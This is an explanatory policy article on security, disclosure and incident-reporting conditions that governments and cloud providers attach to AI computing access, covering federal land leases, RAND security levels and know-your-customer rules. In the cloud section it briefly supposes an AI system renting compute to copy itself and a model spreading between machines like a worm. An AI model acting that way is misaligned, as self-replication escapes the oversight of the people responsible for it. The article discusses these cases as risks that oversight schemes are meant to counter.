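# Security, disclosure and incident-reporting conditions on access to AI computing

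## What it means to attach conditions to computing access

Training and running advanced AI models takes large amounts of processing power, known as compute, which comes from specialized chips in data centers. Few developers own all the compute they use. Most need someone else's land, permit, chips, machines or money, and whoever controls one of these can attach terms to it. An access condition is a duty that a firm or researcher (the recipient) accepts in exchange for privileged access. Access is privileged when the body that controls it (the grantor) may give or withhold it and others do not get it on the same terms. The usual duties are to protect models and machines against theft and sabotage, to disclose certain activities, and to report incidents. Governments, cloud companies and corporate customers have written such terms, and the US government has since revoked some of its own.

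### How an AI developer gets compute

A data center for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, houses tens of thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, put the 2024 capital cost of a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 per chip per year, and electricity adds only about 5 percent to the annual figure. Supplying the power is still the slow part of building a data center, because owners want such expensive hardware running day and night. That requires a steady supply, and a new US transmission line takes ten years to build on average.

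Many developers rent computing power because of the upfront cost of buying it, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power over a network; US rules call the basic form "infrastructure as a service". The customer runs its own workloads, such as training a model or running a trained one (inference), on machines that the provider owns and powers. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power this way, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

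Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows how heavily a developer can rely on rented computing. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reported that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed roughly $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun at midyear. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, put its minimum commitments to three cloud providers at $276.2 billion, including about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. The company also plans data centers of its own, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A developer that builds its own data centers depends less on cloud providers and more on the agencies and utilities that decide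 where and when it may build.

Someone can therefore grant or refuse access at several points:

- A landlord or permitting agency decides whether a data center and its power plant may go up on a site, and how soon.
- An export licensing authority decides which foreign facilities may receive advanced chips.
- A public computing program decides which researchers and firms get time on machines that the state has paid for.
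- A cloud provider decides whom it rents to and can suspend a customer. Heim and colleagues want providers to secure infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.
- A large customer, such as a government department or a bank, decides whose models it buys. It supplies no chips, but its money helps to pay for them.

### The three duties

Security controls are measures that keep outsiders and dishonest insiders from stealing or tampering with a model. For example, a developer might keep its model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do, encrypted on a few guarded servers and ensure that no employee can copy them alone. Weights get special attention because stealing them is much cheaper than training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's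 GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model.

Disclosure means that the recipient of computing access hands over facts only it has. A developer might disclose its owners to its cloud provider and report when it is about to start a training run above a certain size. Some disclosures go to the public instead. Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would publish a safety framework, descriptions of their high-risk models and a risk report at least every six months, as the news site The Decoder summarized it.

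An incident report is a notice of a breach or other specified harmful event that the recipient of the access sends to a named body within a fixed time. For example, a developer that finds an intruder has copied part of its model weights would tell whoever granted the access. A reporting rule must specify what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it, how confidential it is, and the penalty for failing to make it. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, with civil penalties for false statements.

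Each element involves a trade-off. A low reporting threshold captures near misses but also brings in many trivial reports. A short deadline gets a warning out while an attack may still be under way, but that is when the victim knows least about it. Confidentiality makes firms more willing to report candidly, whereas publicity punishes them for the breach itself. The US health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on a public website, which critics call the "wall of shame". *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of US security regimes, describes that site and notes that the department's investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while incidents and complaints rose. Better drafting cannot fix that problem, and reports are of little use if nobody has time to read them. The US nuclear regulator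 makes better use of its reports by sending inspectors to plants with recurring or serious events.

### RAND's five security levels

"Adequate security" is too vague for a contract. Much of the discussion about AI therefore uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study, which ranks a system by the strongest attacker it can likely stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Typical attackers | Examples of measures |
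|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals; capable groups making a modest effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that hinder copying of weights; two independent security layers |
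| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations those states care about most | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight layers |

RAND's researchers based the scale on what attackers can do. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then placed each defense at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

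The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A grantor who writes "SL4" into a lease sets a goal that specialists agree on, but still has to decide which measures would meet it, which specialists dispute.

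SL5 poses a further difficulty because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for reaching it by 2028 or 2029. The attacker it describes is comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft concentrates on what firms must start early, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections, because chipmakers need years to develop such features. Firms might accept a condition requiring suitable buildings and chip orders, but none would accept one requiring SL5 immediately.

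The scale measures only resistance to the theft of weights, so a developer could reach SL4 while selling a criminal ordinary access to its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research ideas, some of which an employee can give away in a brief conversation.

### How a condition differs from a general law

A general law binds everyone in its scope, while a condition binds only those who want what the grantor has, and they can decline. Mitch and colleagues found both kinds of rule among the US regimes they compared. Federal law imposes security duties on health care providers, with fines and, for the worst violations, prison. A cloud company, by contrast, needs to meet the standards of FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, only if it wants those agencies as customers. If it falls short, it can lose the authorization and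 its federal customers. Grantors usually ask for a plan to fix the fault and reserve withdrawal for serious or repeated failures.

Legal mandates and conditions on access also differ in what it takes to create them. Mitch and colleagues sketched a mandatory security regime for high-risk AI developers, which would need an act of Congress, and a program to authorize developers for federal use, which would need only a change in the government's purchasing policy. A private grantor needs even less, since it can rewrite its own contract. Conditions are easier to create but cover only developers who want what is offered, so a developer with no interest in federal customers would have no obligations under the purchasing program.

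Whether a firm signs up depends on a comparison that might be called the participation test. Let *V* be what the firm expects to gain with the privilege, *A* what it expects from its best alternative without it, and *C* the cost of the duties, including delay. The firm accepts when

*V* − *A* > *C*.

Suppose a permit lets a firm power a site with 100,000 H100 chips one year earlier than it otherwise could. By IFP's figures, the facility costs about $1.1 billion a year while idle, so the firm could spend several hundred million dollars on security and still benefit from the permit. If the firm can postpone the chip order or rent elsewhere in the meantime, *A* rises and the same duties may no longer be worth accepting.

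This limits how strict a condition can be. Every added duty raises *C* and drives away the firms that value the privilege least, which may include some with the worst security. Mitch and colleagues accordingly rated their federal-use program "medium" for security and likely compliance, and the mandatory regime "high" on both. These ratings are judgments, and the researchers had too little public data on security performance to say which kind of regime protects best.

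The grantor also needs leverage after the deal is done, because the threat of withdrawal works only while there is something left to withdraw. An agency that permits a data center loses most of its leverage once the building is up, unless the permit or lease comes up for renewal. A cloud provider supplies computing day by day and could stop at any time. But Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver capacity, so a provider that cut Anthropic off would forgo tens of billions of dollars in revenue. That makes the threat hard to believe for anything short of a grave breach.

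### The case for conditions and the main objection

The argument for attaching security duties to compute is that a developer bears only part of the harm when its model weights are stolen. The developer loses some of its lead over competitors, but the public may face a hostile state or a criminal group with an unrestricted copy of a dangerous model. The developer will therefore spend less on security than the public interest requires, even if it is careful by its own standards. Competition makes this shortfall worse. According to IFP, American AI firms are racing one another, and one that paid for defenses against China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind those that did not. IFP proposes offering faster permits and help with energy in designated "Special Compute Zones" in return for security commitments, so that a firm that spends on security also gets its data center sooner.

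Defenders of self-regulation reply that developers already have good reason to guard their most valuable property, and several have published security frameworks. That argument is fair for ordinary criminals and commercial spies but weaker for attacks by states, where defense costs the most and much of the harm falls on others. A condition on computing access can make up for this weaker incentive at the firms that accept it, but it does less about weaknesses shared across the industry. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that many sectors build on a handful of models, so a flaw in one can spread through all the software built on it. ARI wants Congress to let the executive set security baselines for AI infrastructure as a whole, which is closer to a general law than to a condition on access.

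The main objection is that accepting a condition may not be voluntary. Mitch and colleagues count nuclear licensing as mandatory because nobody can run a nuclear power plant without a license, even though its sanction, like that of a condition, includes loss of a privilege. Compute may be similar for a frontier developer. If a firm has no workable alternative (*A* is close to zero), it will accept almost any duty that leaves it in business, so its agreement is not evidence that the duty is reasonable. The grantor is then regulating, often with fewer safeguards. US agencies that mandate security rules for an industry must first assess the costs and burdens, as the Department of Homeland Security did for chemical plants. A clause in a lease or a cloud contract can take effect without that assessment.

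How much force a condition has depends on who grants the access. A developer that dislikes the terms for federal land can look for private land. One that wants restricted chips for a foreign data center cannot lawfully avoid the export authority, and a customer that needs a very large cluster soon has only a few cloud providers to ask. Grantors can also choose to consult others about their conditions. FedRAMP, for example, seeks public comment on key documents and takes advice from a committee that includes industry members. A private cloud provider has no comparable duty to consult when it changes its terms.

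## Federal land and faster permits in exchange for security

The US government owns large sites near high-voltage power lines, and an AI developer that wants to build quickly may accept considerable oversight to use one. The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which President Biden signed on January 14, six days before leaving office, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for frontier AI data centers and to write security, disclosure and evaluation requirements into the leases. President Trump revoked the order that July. The Energy Department has since offered land for the same purpose on less demanding terms.

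### The terms of Executive Order 14141

Each department had until the end of February 2025 to identify at least three suitable sites, if possible. The departments would choose developers by June 30, and agencies would aim to issue all construction permits by the end of the year. The target for full operation was the end of 2027. The developer would get a site and could save time, but it would receive no subsidy and would pay for everything, including the fair market value of the land, the environmental reviews, any new transmission lines and the eventual removal of the facility.

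Section 4(e) told the departments to ask each applicant to state in its bid what frontier training it planned to do at the site and what "lab-security measures" it proposed, including rules on access for people and materials. The term covered steps to detect, prevent or mitigate physical, cyber and other threats to the data center or the information inside it. The departments would therefore have had this information before choosing a developer.

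Under section 4(g), the departments would then judge the bids against sixteen criteria. One was the strength of the proposed safety and security measures and the bidder's ability to carry them out. The others included financing, technical staff, energy efficiency, labor standards and experience with permits. The criteria were not weighted, so a department could have preferred a well-financed bidder with mediocre security.

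The same section included rules meant to keep the sites from going only to large companies. If at least one qualified joint bid came from two or more small or medium-sized organizations, the departments had to select one. They also had to offer such bidders technical help, consult the Attorney General about the effects on competition, and consider whether a bidder already had a federal site.

Section 4(h) set out what the leases should require. The main security term required adherence to technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. It applied to facilities, equipment, data and model weights developed, modified, used or stored at the site. Read literally, the duty would still apply to weights trained on federal land after the developer copied them to a commercial data center, which matters because a thief will target the least protected copy.

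The order left the choice of standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI models. They were to pick from existing standards while the Institute wrote new guidelines for frontier training. A lease signed in 2025 would therefore have relied mostly on general computer-security standards. Unlike RAND's security levels, the order did not specify how strong an attacker the site had to withstand.

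Owners and operators also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the Institute, on joint research and evaluations. The evaluations would assess national-security and other significant risks of models developed, run or stored at the site, so the requirement would have covered an operator that only hosted another company's model. Owners and operators had to cooperate, but the Institute gained no power to stop a training run or a release if a model did badly in an evaluation. A separate clause called for recurring assessments of what models developed on federal sites meant for national security, and for government access to those models on terms at least as good as the market rate.

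The clearest disclosure duty required firms to report information about investors in the site and in the AI models operating there, as far as the government needed it to judge national-security risks. The government could act on this information, because firms also had to limit the role of any person whom the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy considered a security concern.

Section 4(i) dealt with the computing hardware. The Defense Department had one year to issue regulations for its own sites, including a requirement to meet the "high-impact" standards of FedRAMP, the federal cloud program. The Energy Department was to impose substantially the same rules on its land, as far as the law allowed. These regulations were the only security provision for which the order expressly called for penalties.

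Finally, operators had to plan how to offer startups and small firms, on nondiscriminatory terms, any computing power that was not dedicated to frontier training or otherwise allocated. There was no minimum share or price limit, so an operator that used all its machines for frontier training would not have had to offer them any capacity.

### No duty to report incidents

None of these terms required a firm to report a security incident. A lessee that found an intruder had copied its model weights would have had no express duty under the White House order to tell the department that owned the land. The order also did not provide for inspections or outside audits of the security measures.

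A reporting duty could still have arisen indirectly. FedRAMP takes its standards from a NIST catalog that includes controls on incident response, and the hardware regulations might have turned those controls into an obligation to the landlord. The memorandum with the AI Safety Institute might also have included a reporting duty. In either case, officials would have had to decide what counted as an incident, how soon a firm had to report it and to whom.

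The departments also had wide discretion to drop terms. They were to impose the bid requirements and lease conditions only as far as they judged that these served national defense, national security or the public interest. An official who found the evaluation agreement inconvenient could have left it out by judging that it served none of these purposes, and the order gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

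### The proposal for Special Compute Zones

IFP published a more ambitious version of the same exchange shortly after Biden signed the order. In a Special Compute Zone, the federal government would speed up the construction of AI training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. The zones might be on federal land, near nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, or in areas with good geothermal resources. The government would also help finance power plants, and in return developers would have to build defenses that could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

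IFP had three criticisms of the January order:

- It opened federal land without a full plan for faster permits or for shortages of equipment such as gas turbines. Energy projects on federal land automatically trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), so a federal site can be slower than a private one.
- It required clean power, although IFP expected gas turbines to provide much of the electricity in the near term.
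- Its security requirements were too weak to keep adversaries from stealing the most important models.

On security, IFP wanted developers, data center operators and their users to comply with existing standards and certification schemes, including:

- Level 3 of the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, for contractors that hold information of interest to state-sponsored hackers
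- the "optimal" level of the federal cybersecurity agency's zero trust model, which gives each user access only to what a task requires
- FedRAMP's high-impact baseline
- NIST's framework for secure software development
- NIST's AI supplement to that framework
- NIST's standard for protecting controlled unclassified information, SP 800-171
- the federal standard for hardware that processes and protects sensitive data, FIPS 140-3

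IFP conceded that this list was only a baseline, neither complete nor well targeted at the strongest attackers. A developer could hold every certificate on the list and still have its model stolen by an intelligence agency, because much of the list exists to protect government information or ordinary software. A training cluster has different weak points, such as the very fast connections between thousands of chips that all need access to the weights.

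IFP proposed that the government supply some of the missing expertise. NIST would look for gaps in the hardware standards. Intelligence agencies would advise on threats and help to screen staff and track shipments of equipment. A federal red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) would test the data centers with the most advanced known methods. This bargain is more realistic than requiring SL5 from the start, because a firm could promise to work toward that level but could not certify on day one that it had reached it. The plan's weakness is that it needs a great deal of time from a small number of government specialists.

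IFP cited the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial resources to national defense, as legal authority. The government could tell suppliers to fill these data centers' orders for turbines and transformers first, and it could make loans with security conditions. IFP pointed to the subsidies for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a precedent. Under that program, the Commerce Department can require regular security reports and take money back from firms that break the conditions. The power to reclaim money continues after construction ends, when a permit no longer gives the government leverage.

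### What six months of faster power is worth

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a firm would spend on security in exchange for a faster permit under the participation test (*V* − *A* > *C*). A site with 100,000 H100 chips and no power wastes about $1.1 billion of capital a year (100,000 chips × $45,000 each ÷ 4 years), or about $560 million in six months. If the firm already has the chips on site, that is a reasonable estimate of what a permit six months earlier is worth, since the firm must earn at least that much from the chips in an average half-year to recover their cost.

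Most firms that apply for a permit are not in that position. Let *s* be the share of the capital that the firm has already committed when the delay begins. With *N* chips, capital of *K* per chip, a useful life of *L* years and a delay of *t* years, the cost of idle capital is

*s* × *N* × (*K* ÷ *L*) × *t*.

If the firm has bought everything, *s* is 1 and the cost is $560 million. If it has paid only for the building and electrical equipment, and these make up a quarter of the total, the cost falls to about $140 million, because the firm can order the chips later. It may get better ones, as Nvidia now releases new chips every year. The firm still loses six months of profit and may fall behind competitors. For a frontier developer, those losses could exceed the cost of idle capital, but the developer can reduce them by renting computing power elsewhere.

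The benefit also comes once, whereas security costs recur every year. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offers land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, anticipates that data centers there will operate for ten years or more. Over ten years, ignoring interest, a gain of $560 million would cover security costs of $56 million a year, and a gain of $140 million would cover $14 million a year.

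The sums are far larger for a Special Compute Zone. On IFP's assumptions, an H100 draws up to 875 watts including cooling and other overheads, so 5 gigawatts could run about 5.7 million of them. If the owner had bought all the chips, leaving them idle for six months would cost about $32 billion. Almost any security program is cheap by comparison, which suggests that this kind of bargain works best for the largest projects.

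All these figures use 2024 costs for the H100, which Nvidia has since superseded with the B200. The B200 draws 1,000 watts by itself, compared with 700 for the H100, so the same power supply runs fewer chips. A firm planning a site in 2026 would need to use its own prices in the formula.

The time saved is also uncertain, because it depends on the piece of land. The Department of Energy offers two areas at Oak Ridge, one of which still needs an environmental review before construction can normally begin. A 2011 assessment already covers a range of industrial uses on the other, but part of that land is in the Manhattan Project National Historical Park and has its own restrictions.

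### Revocation and the new permitting order

President Trump revoked the January order on July 23, 2025, in a one-sentence section of the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025). The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), objected to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" for data centers on federal land. The revocation also removed the terms on model weights, evaluations, investors and spare compute. The Defense Department had almost six months left to write the hardware regulations.

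The new order offers help to a broad class of "qualifying projects". An AI data center can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The benefits may include loans, grants, tax incentives and quicker environmental reviews. The Interior and Energy Departments must also offer sites on federal land. The Defense Department may lease land on military installations, subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base and its personnel. The order imposes no cybersecurity, disclosure or incident-reporting duties on firms that receive these benefits, and it sets nothing aside for small bidders.

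The White House order partly addressed two of IFP's criticisms, since it aims to speed up permits and lists gas turbines among the equipment eligible for support. But it dropped the security requirements that IFP had wanted to strengthen.

This also makes it harder to bring the old conditions back. Much of the new help, including the quicker reviews, is available on private land too. A developer that can get it there without security duties has a better alternative than before, so *A* has risen and the extra value of a federal site has fallen. A future administration could write the January terms into new leases, but it would have less to offer in return unless it also attached conditions to the permits and loans.

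### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

The day after the new order, the Department of Energy named four of the sixteen sites it had considered: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). It requested proposals for the Idaho site that September (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). Requests for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed on September 30 and for Paducah on October 31, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

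The Oak Ridge request, which covers about 245 acres, shows how much of the January order survived in practice.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 (revoked) | Oak Ridge request (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical standards, with model weights expressly included | A security plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks, which the department and the winning bidder refine together |
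| Hardware | Regulations using FedRAMP's high-impact standards, with penalties | A final plan "based on existing standards", with none named |
| Model evaluations | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Not among the general lease requirements |
| Ownership | Reports on investors; limits on those who pose a security concern | Majority US ownership and control; disclosure of foreign connections; continuing reviews |
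| Spare compute | A plan to offer it to startups and small firms | Bidders may offer computing power to the department or its researchers |
| Incident reports | No express duty | Reporting duties left to the final lease |

The security plan is described only briefly, but the Department of Energy will keep reviewing and monitoring security for the life of the lease. It can require further measures if it finds a risk, and it can terminate the lease if the tenant cannot sufficiently reduce a significant risk. Its staff may enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. The January order contained nothing this specific about what would happen after a tenant moved in.

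The department also keeps more leverage than an agency that has only issued a permit. When a lease ends, for whatever reason, the tenant must remove its buildings and restore the land at its own expense, unless the government decides to keep the buildings without compensation. Losing the lease could therefore cost a tenant billions of dollars. But a department that wants new AI data centers quickly is unlikely to have one demolished over a poor security review, so in ordinary cases it will probably have to negotiate.

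Security counts for less when the department compares bids. The security plan is one of seventeen items in the "project plan", which belongs to the least important group of selection factors. Payment to the government and financial strength matter most, so a strong security plan will seldom win a lease by itself. The department may exclude any bidder whose proposal presents an unacceptable risk, so a bad security plan can still rule a bidder out. The department also considers a bidder's willingness to follow the site's security rules as part of experience and past performance, a separate and more important factor.

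Two legal details weaken the plan further. The department treats the lease as a real estate transaction exempt from federal procurement rules, so the cybersecurity clauses in those rules do not apply automatically. Bids are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The act has exemptions for confidential material, but the department advises bidders to leave out critically sensitive proprietary detail. Officials may therefore have to judge a security plan without its most informative parts, at least until they speak to the bidder.

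The conditions on ownership remain strict. The tenant must disclose foreign connections for itself and its project partners, and update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change. The department can exclude a participant, reject the bid or end the lease over a foreign-influence risk that it cannot reduce, and bidders cannot appeal its review decision. These conditions address the risk of a hostile investor or partner, but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency from breaking into the network of a wholly American company.

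The request's section on notification and reporting is a single sentence that leaves the details to the finalized lease. The request also lists clauses that the department may add to a lease, and one on kickbacks suggests what an incident-reporting duty could look like. It requires a tenant with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has paid or taken a bribe to report it promptly in writing to the inspector general, the agency head or the Attorney General. The clause specifies what must be reported and to whom, but "promptly" is a vague deadline. A similar clause could cover the theft of model weights, with a deadline in hours or days.

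### Standards for high-security data centers

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released on the same day as the permitting order, took up the lack of suitable standards. It called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead the creation of new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

The recommendation covered data centers for military and intelligence use, so such standards would not automatically bind a commercial tenant on Energy Department land, though a lease could adopt them by reference. The Oak Ridge request, which the Department of Energy revised in October 2025, instead anticipated a plan based on existing standards, and IFP had already found the main ones inadequate against the strongest attackers. The 2026 draft requirements for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues are more suitable, particularly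 for a site where construction has not begun.

### The Savannah River selection

The Savannah River project may be an early test of which terms end up in a lease. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, runs the bidding there. When it offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, NNSA (2025) said it would compare proposals on technological readiness, finances and plans for meeting regulatory and permitting requirements. Bidders had to be majority US-owned and undergo foreign-influence reviews, as at Oak Ridge, according to a summary of the request in Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*.

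On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had selected Amentum, an engineering and government-services company, to negotiate a phased lease. The proposal combines a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, which would start with natural gas and move to nuclear power. Any lease still depended on the negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations, so the parties could agree on terms for protecting model weights and reporting incidents.

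Those terms are harder to apply to Amentum because it is not a frontier AI developer. If it builds the data center and another company trains models there, the lease binds Amentum but not the company that holds the weights and employs the people who could leak them. The January order partly addressed this by covering any model run or stored at the site. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy forbids subleases without its written approval, so it could insist on security terms before letting an AI developer take over a building. A customer that only rents computing power over a network may not be a subtenant, in which case the cloud provider would have to find out who the customer is and what it is doing.

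## US plans for cloud providers to identify and report AI customers

A cloud provider is well placed to check on the AI developers that rent its machines, because it bills them and can close their accounts. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have given the government more information about who uses large amounts of computing power. The January proposal would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The September proposal would have required American developers and owners of large computing clusters to report on themselves. Neither appears to have become a final rule by December 2026.

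### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Banks must establish who their clients are before doing business with them, a practice called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for companies that supply large amounts of compute. Brad Smith of Microsoft, a large cloud provider, had already called for such checks. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, which had no duty to check who was renting them.

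Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals outright, but Egan and Heim argued against it. The US cannot take back an exported chip, and its new owner can combine it with others into a large cluster. With a rented chip, the provider can cut off access. The provider also knows how much computing power each customer uses, so the government could allow small rentals and stop large ones. A ban would give up this control and encourage Chinese customers to develop their own chips or rent elsewhere. The argument depends on the provider knowing who the customer is, so identity checks have to come first.

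The scheme would apply above a threshold number of total computing operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. The government would revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient. Providers would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. Export rules could then stop providers from supplying more than the threshold amount of computing to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

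A customer might try to stay under the threshold by dividing a training run among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to work together, and asked the government to explain how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. They also considered the possibility that a customer could be an AI system seeking computing power for its own use, such as making copies of itself. Providers could make this harder by dealing only with legitimate legal entities.

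### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim, Egan and six co-authors expanded the idea in 2024. Heim and colleagues compared cloud providers with airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. They described four similar roles for providers:

- Securing infrastructure means protecting customers' models and data. A provider might stop a thief from copying model weights, or stop an attack on a widely used model from shutting down the services that depend on it.
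- Keeping records means noting who used how much compute. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use the records to look for whoever trained it.
- Verifying activity means checking what customers claim. If a developer reports no training run above a legal threshold, its provider can compare that with the compute it supplied.
- Enforcing rules means limiting or cutting off customers who break them. A provider might refuse to run a model that lacks a required license, or shut down one that spreads between machines like a computer worm.

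Providers already keep many of the necessary records for billing. Verification is harder because a provider can usually estimate a workload's size but cannot check what data went into it without access to the customer's code and data. Enforcement is also difficult because providers are reluctant to cut off their largest customers.

Heim and colleagues limited the scheme to frontier developers because the most capable, and so most dangerous, models need the most compute. Few customers run workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so most businesses would face no new checks. But the scheme would miss a criminal who rents a few servers to run someone else's model.

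They also wanted to cover compute that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise, a developer with its own data centers could avoid the checks because it is not a cloud provider's customer.

### Whose identity the January 2024 proposal covered

The Commerce Department adopted the know-your-customer idea without the threshold. Its first proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The proposal was meant to carry out two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties covering resellers and AI training.

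The identity checks had no threshold because of the concern about hackers, who may need only a cheap server and can move to another when a provider closes their account. The checks applied to every foreign customer of a US cloud provider, even one using a free trial. They covered virtual private servers, proxy services and content delivery networks as well as clusters of AI chips. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the upper figure, it assumed that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resold cloud services.

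A provider first had to find out whether each prospective customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. If all of them were US persons, the remaining duties did not apply to the account. Otherwise the provider had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account. It did not have to collect national identity numbers, because Commerce considered that too burdensome.

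The provider then had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner. It could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who they were. Its written program had to explain when the provider would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks were pending, and when the provider would close an account after the checks failed. The provider had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or someone last used it. Each year it had to certify its program to Commerce, which could request an audit.

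Because American customers were excluded, a foreign hacker posing as an American would face only the "reasonable due diligence" that providers had to apply to anyone claiming to be a US person, and a real American criminal would face no further check. Heim and colleagues saw a similar problem with frontier models, since American developers might well build dangerous ones, and proposed extending the records and checks to domestic customers with very large workloads.

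### What foreign resellers had to do

Many customers buy from a reseller, so the company that owns the machines may not know their names. Under the January proposal, a US provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same minimum standards. The provider would have to certify each reseller's program every year and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request.

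If the provider had evidence that a reseller was not running its program, or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The US government could enforce this access condition without direct power over the reseller. A foreign reseller would accept the duty because it wanted American computing power, and the provider would face penalties if it kept supplying a reseller that broke the terms.

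### When a provider had to report a training run

The January proposal also required providers to report AI training by foreign customers when they knew that a transaction had resulted, or could result, in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities or deceiving people into giving up passwords. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, to later rules, so providers could not tell from the proposal which training runs they would have to report.

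"Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer it if a provider deliberately refused to look at the facts. A provider that rented out a huge cluster could not avoid the duty by not asking what the customer would use it for.

Commerce gave examples that went beyond ordinary rentals. A US company might invest in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits, with reason to believe that the developer would use them for such a model. A training run might also meet the technical conditions only after a change in the procedure, and the duty to report would then arise partway through the run.

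The provider had to file within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its provider, which had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It also had to describe the security of the trained weights and any incident in the past four years in which someone had gained unauthorized access to model weights or source code.

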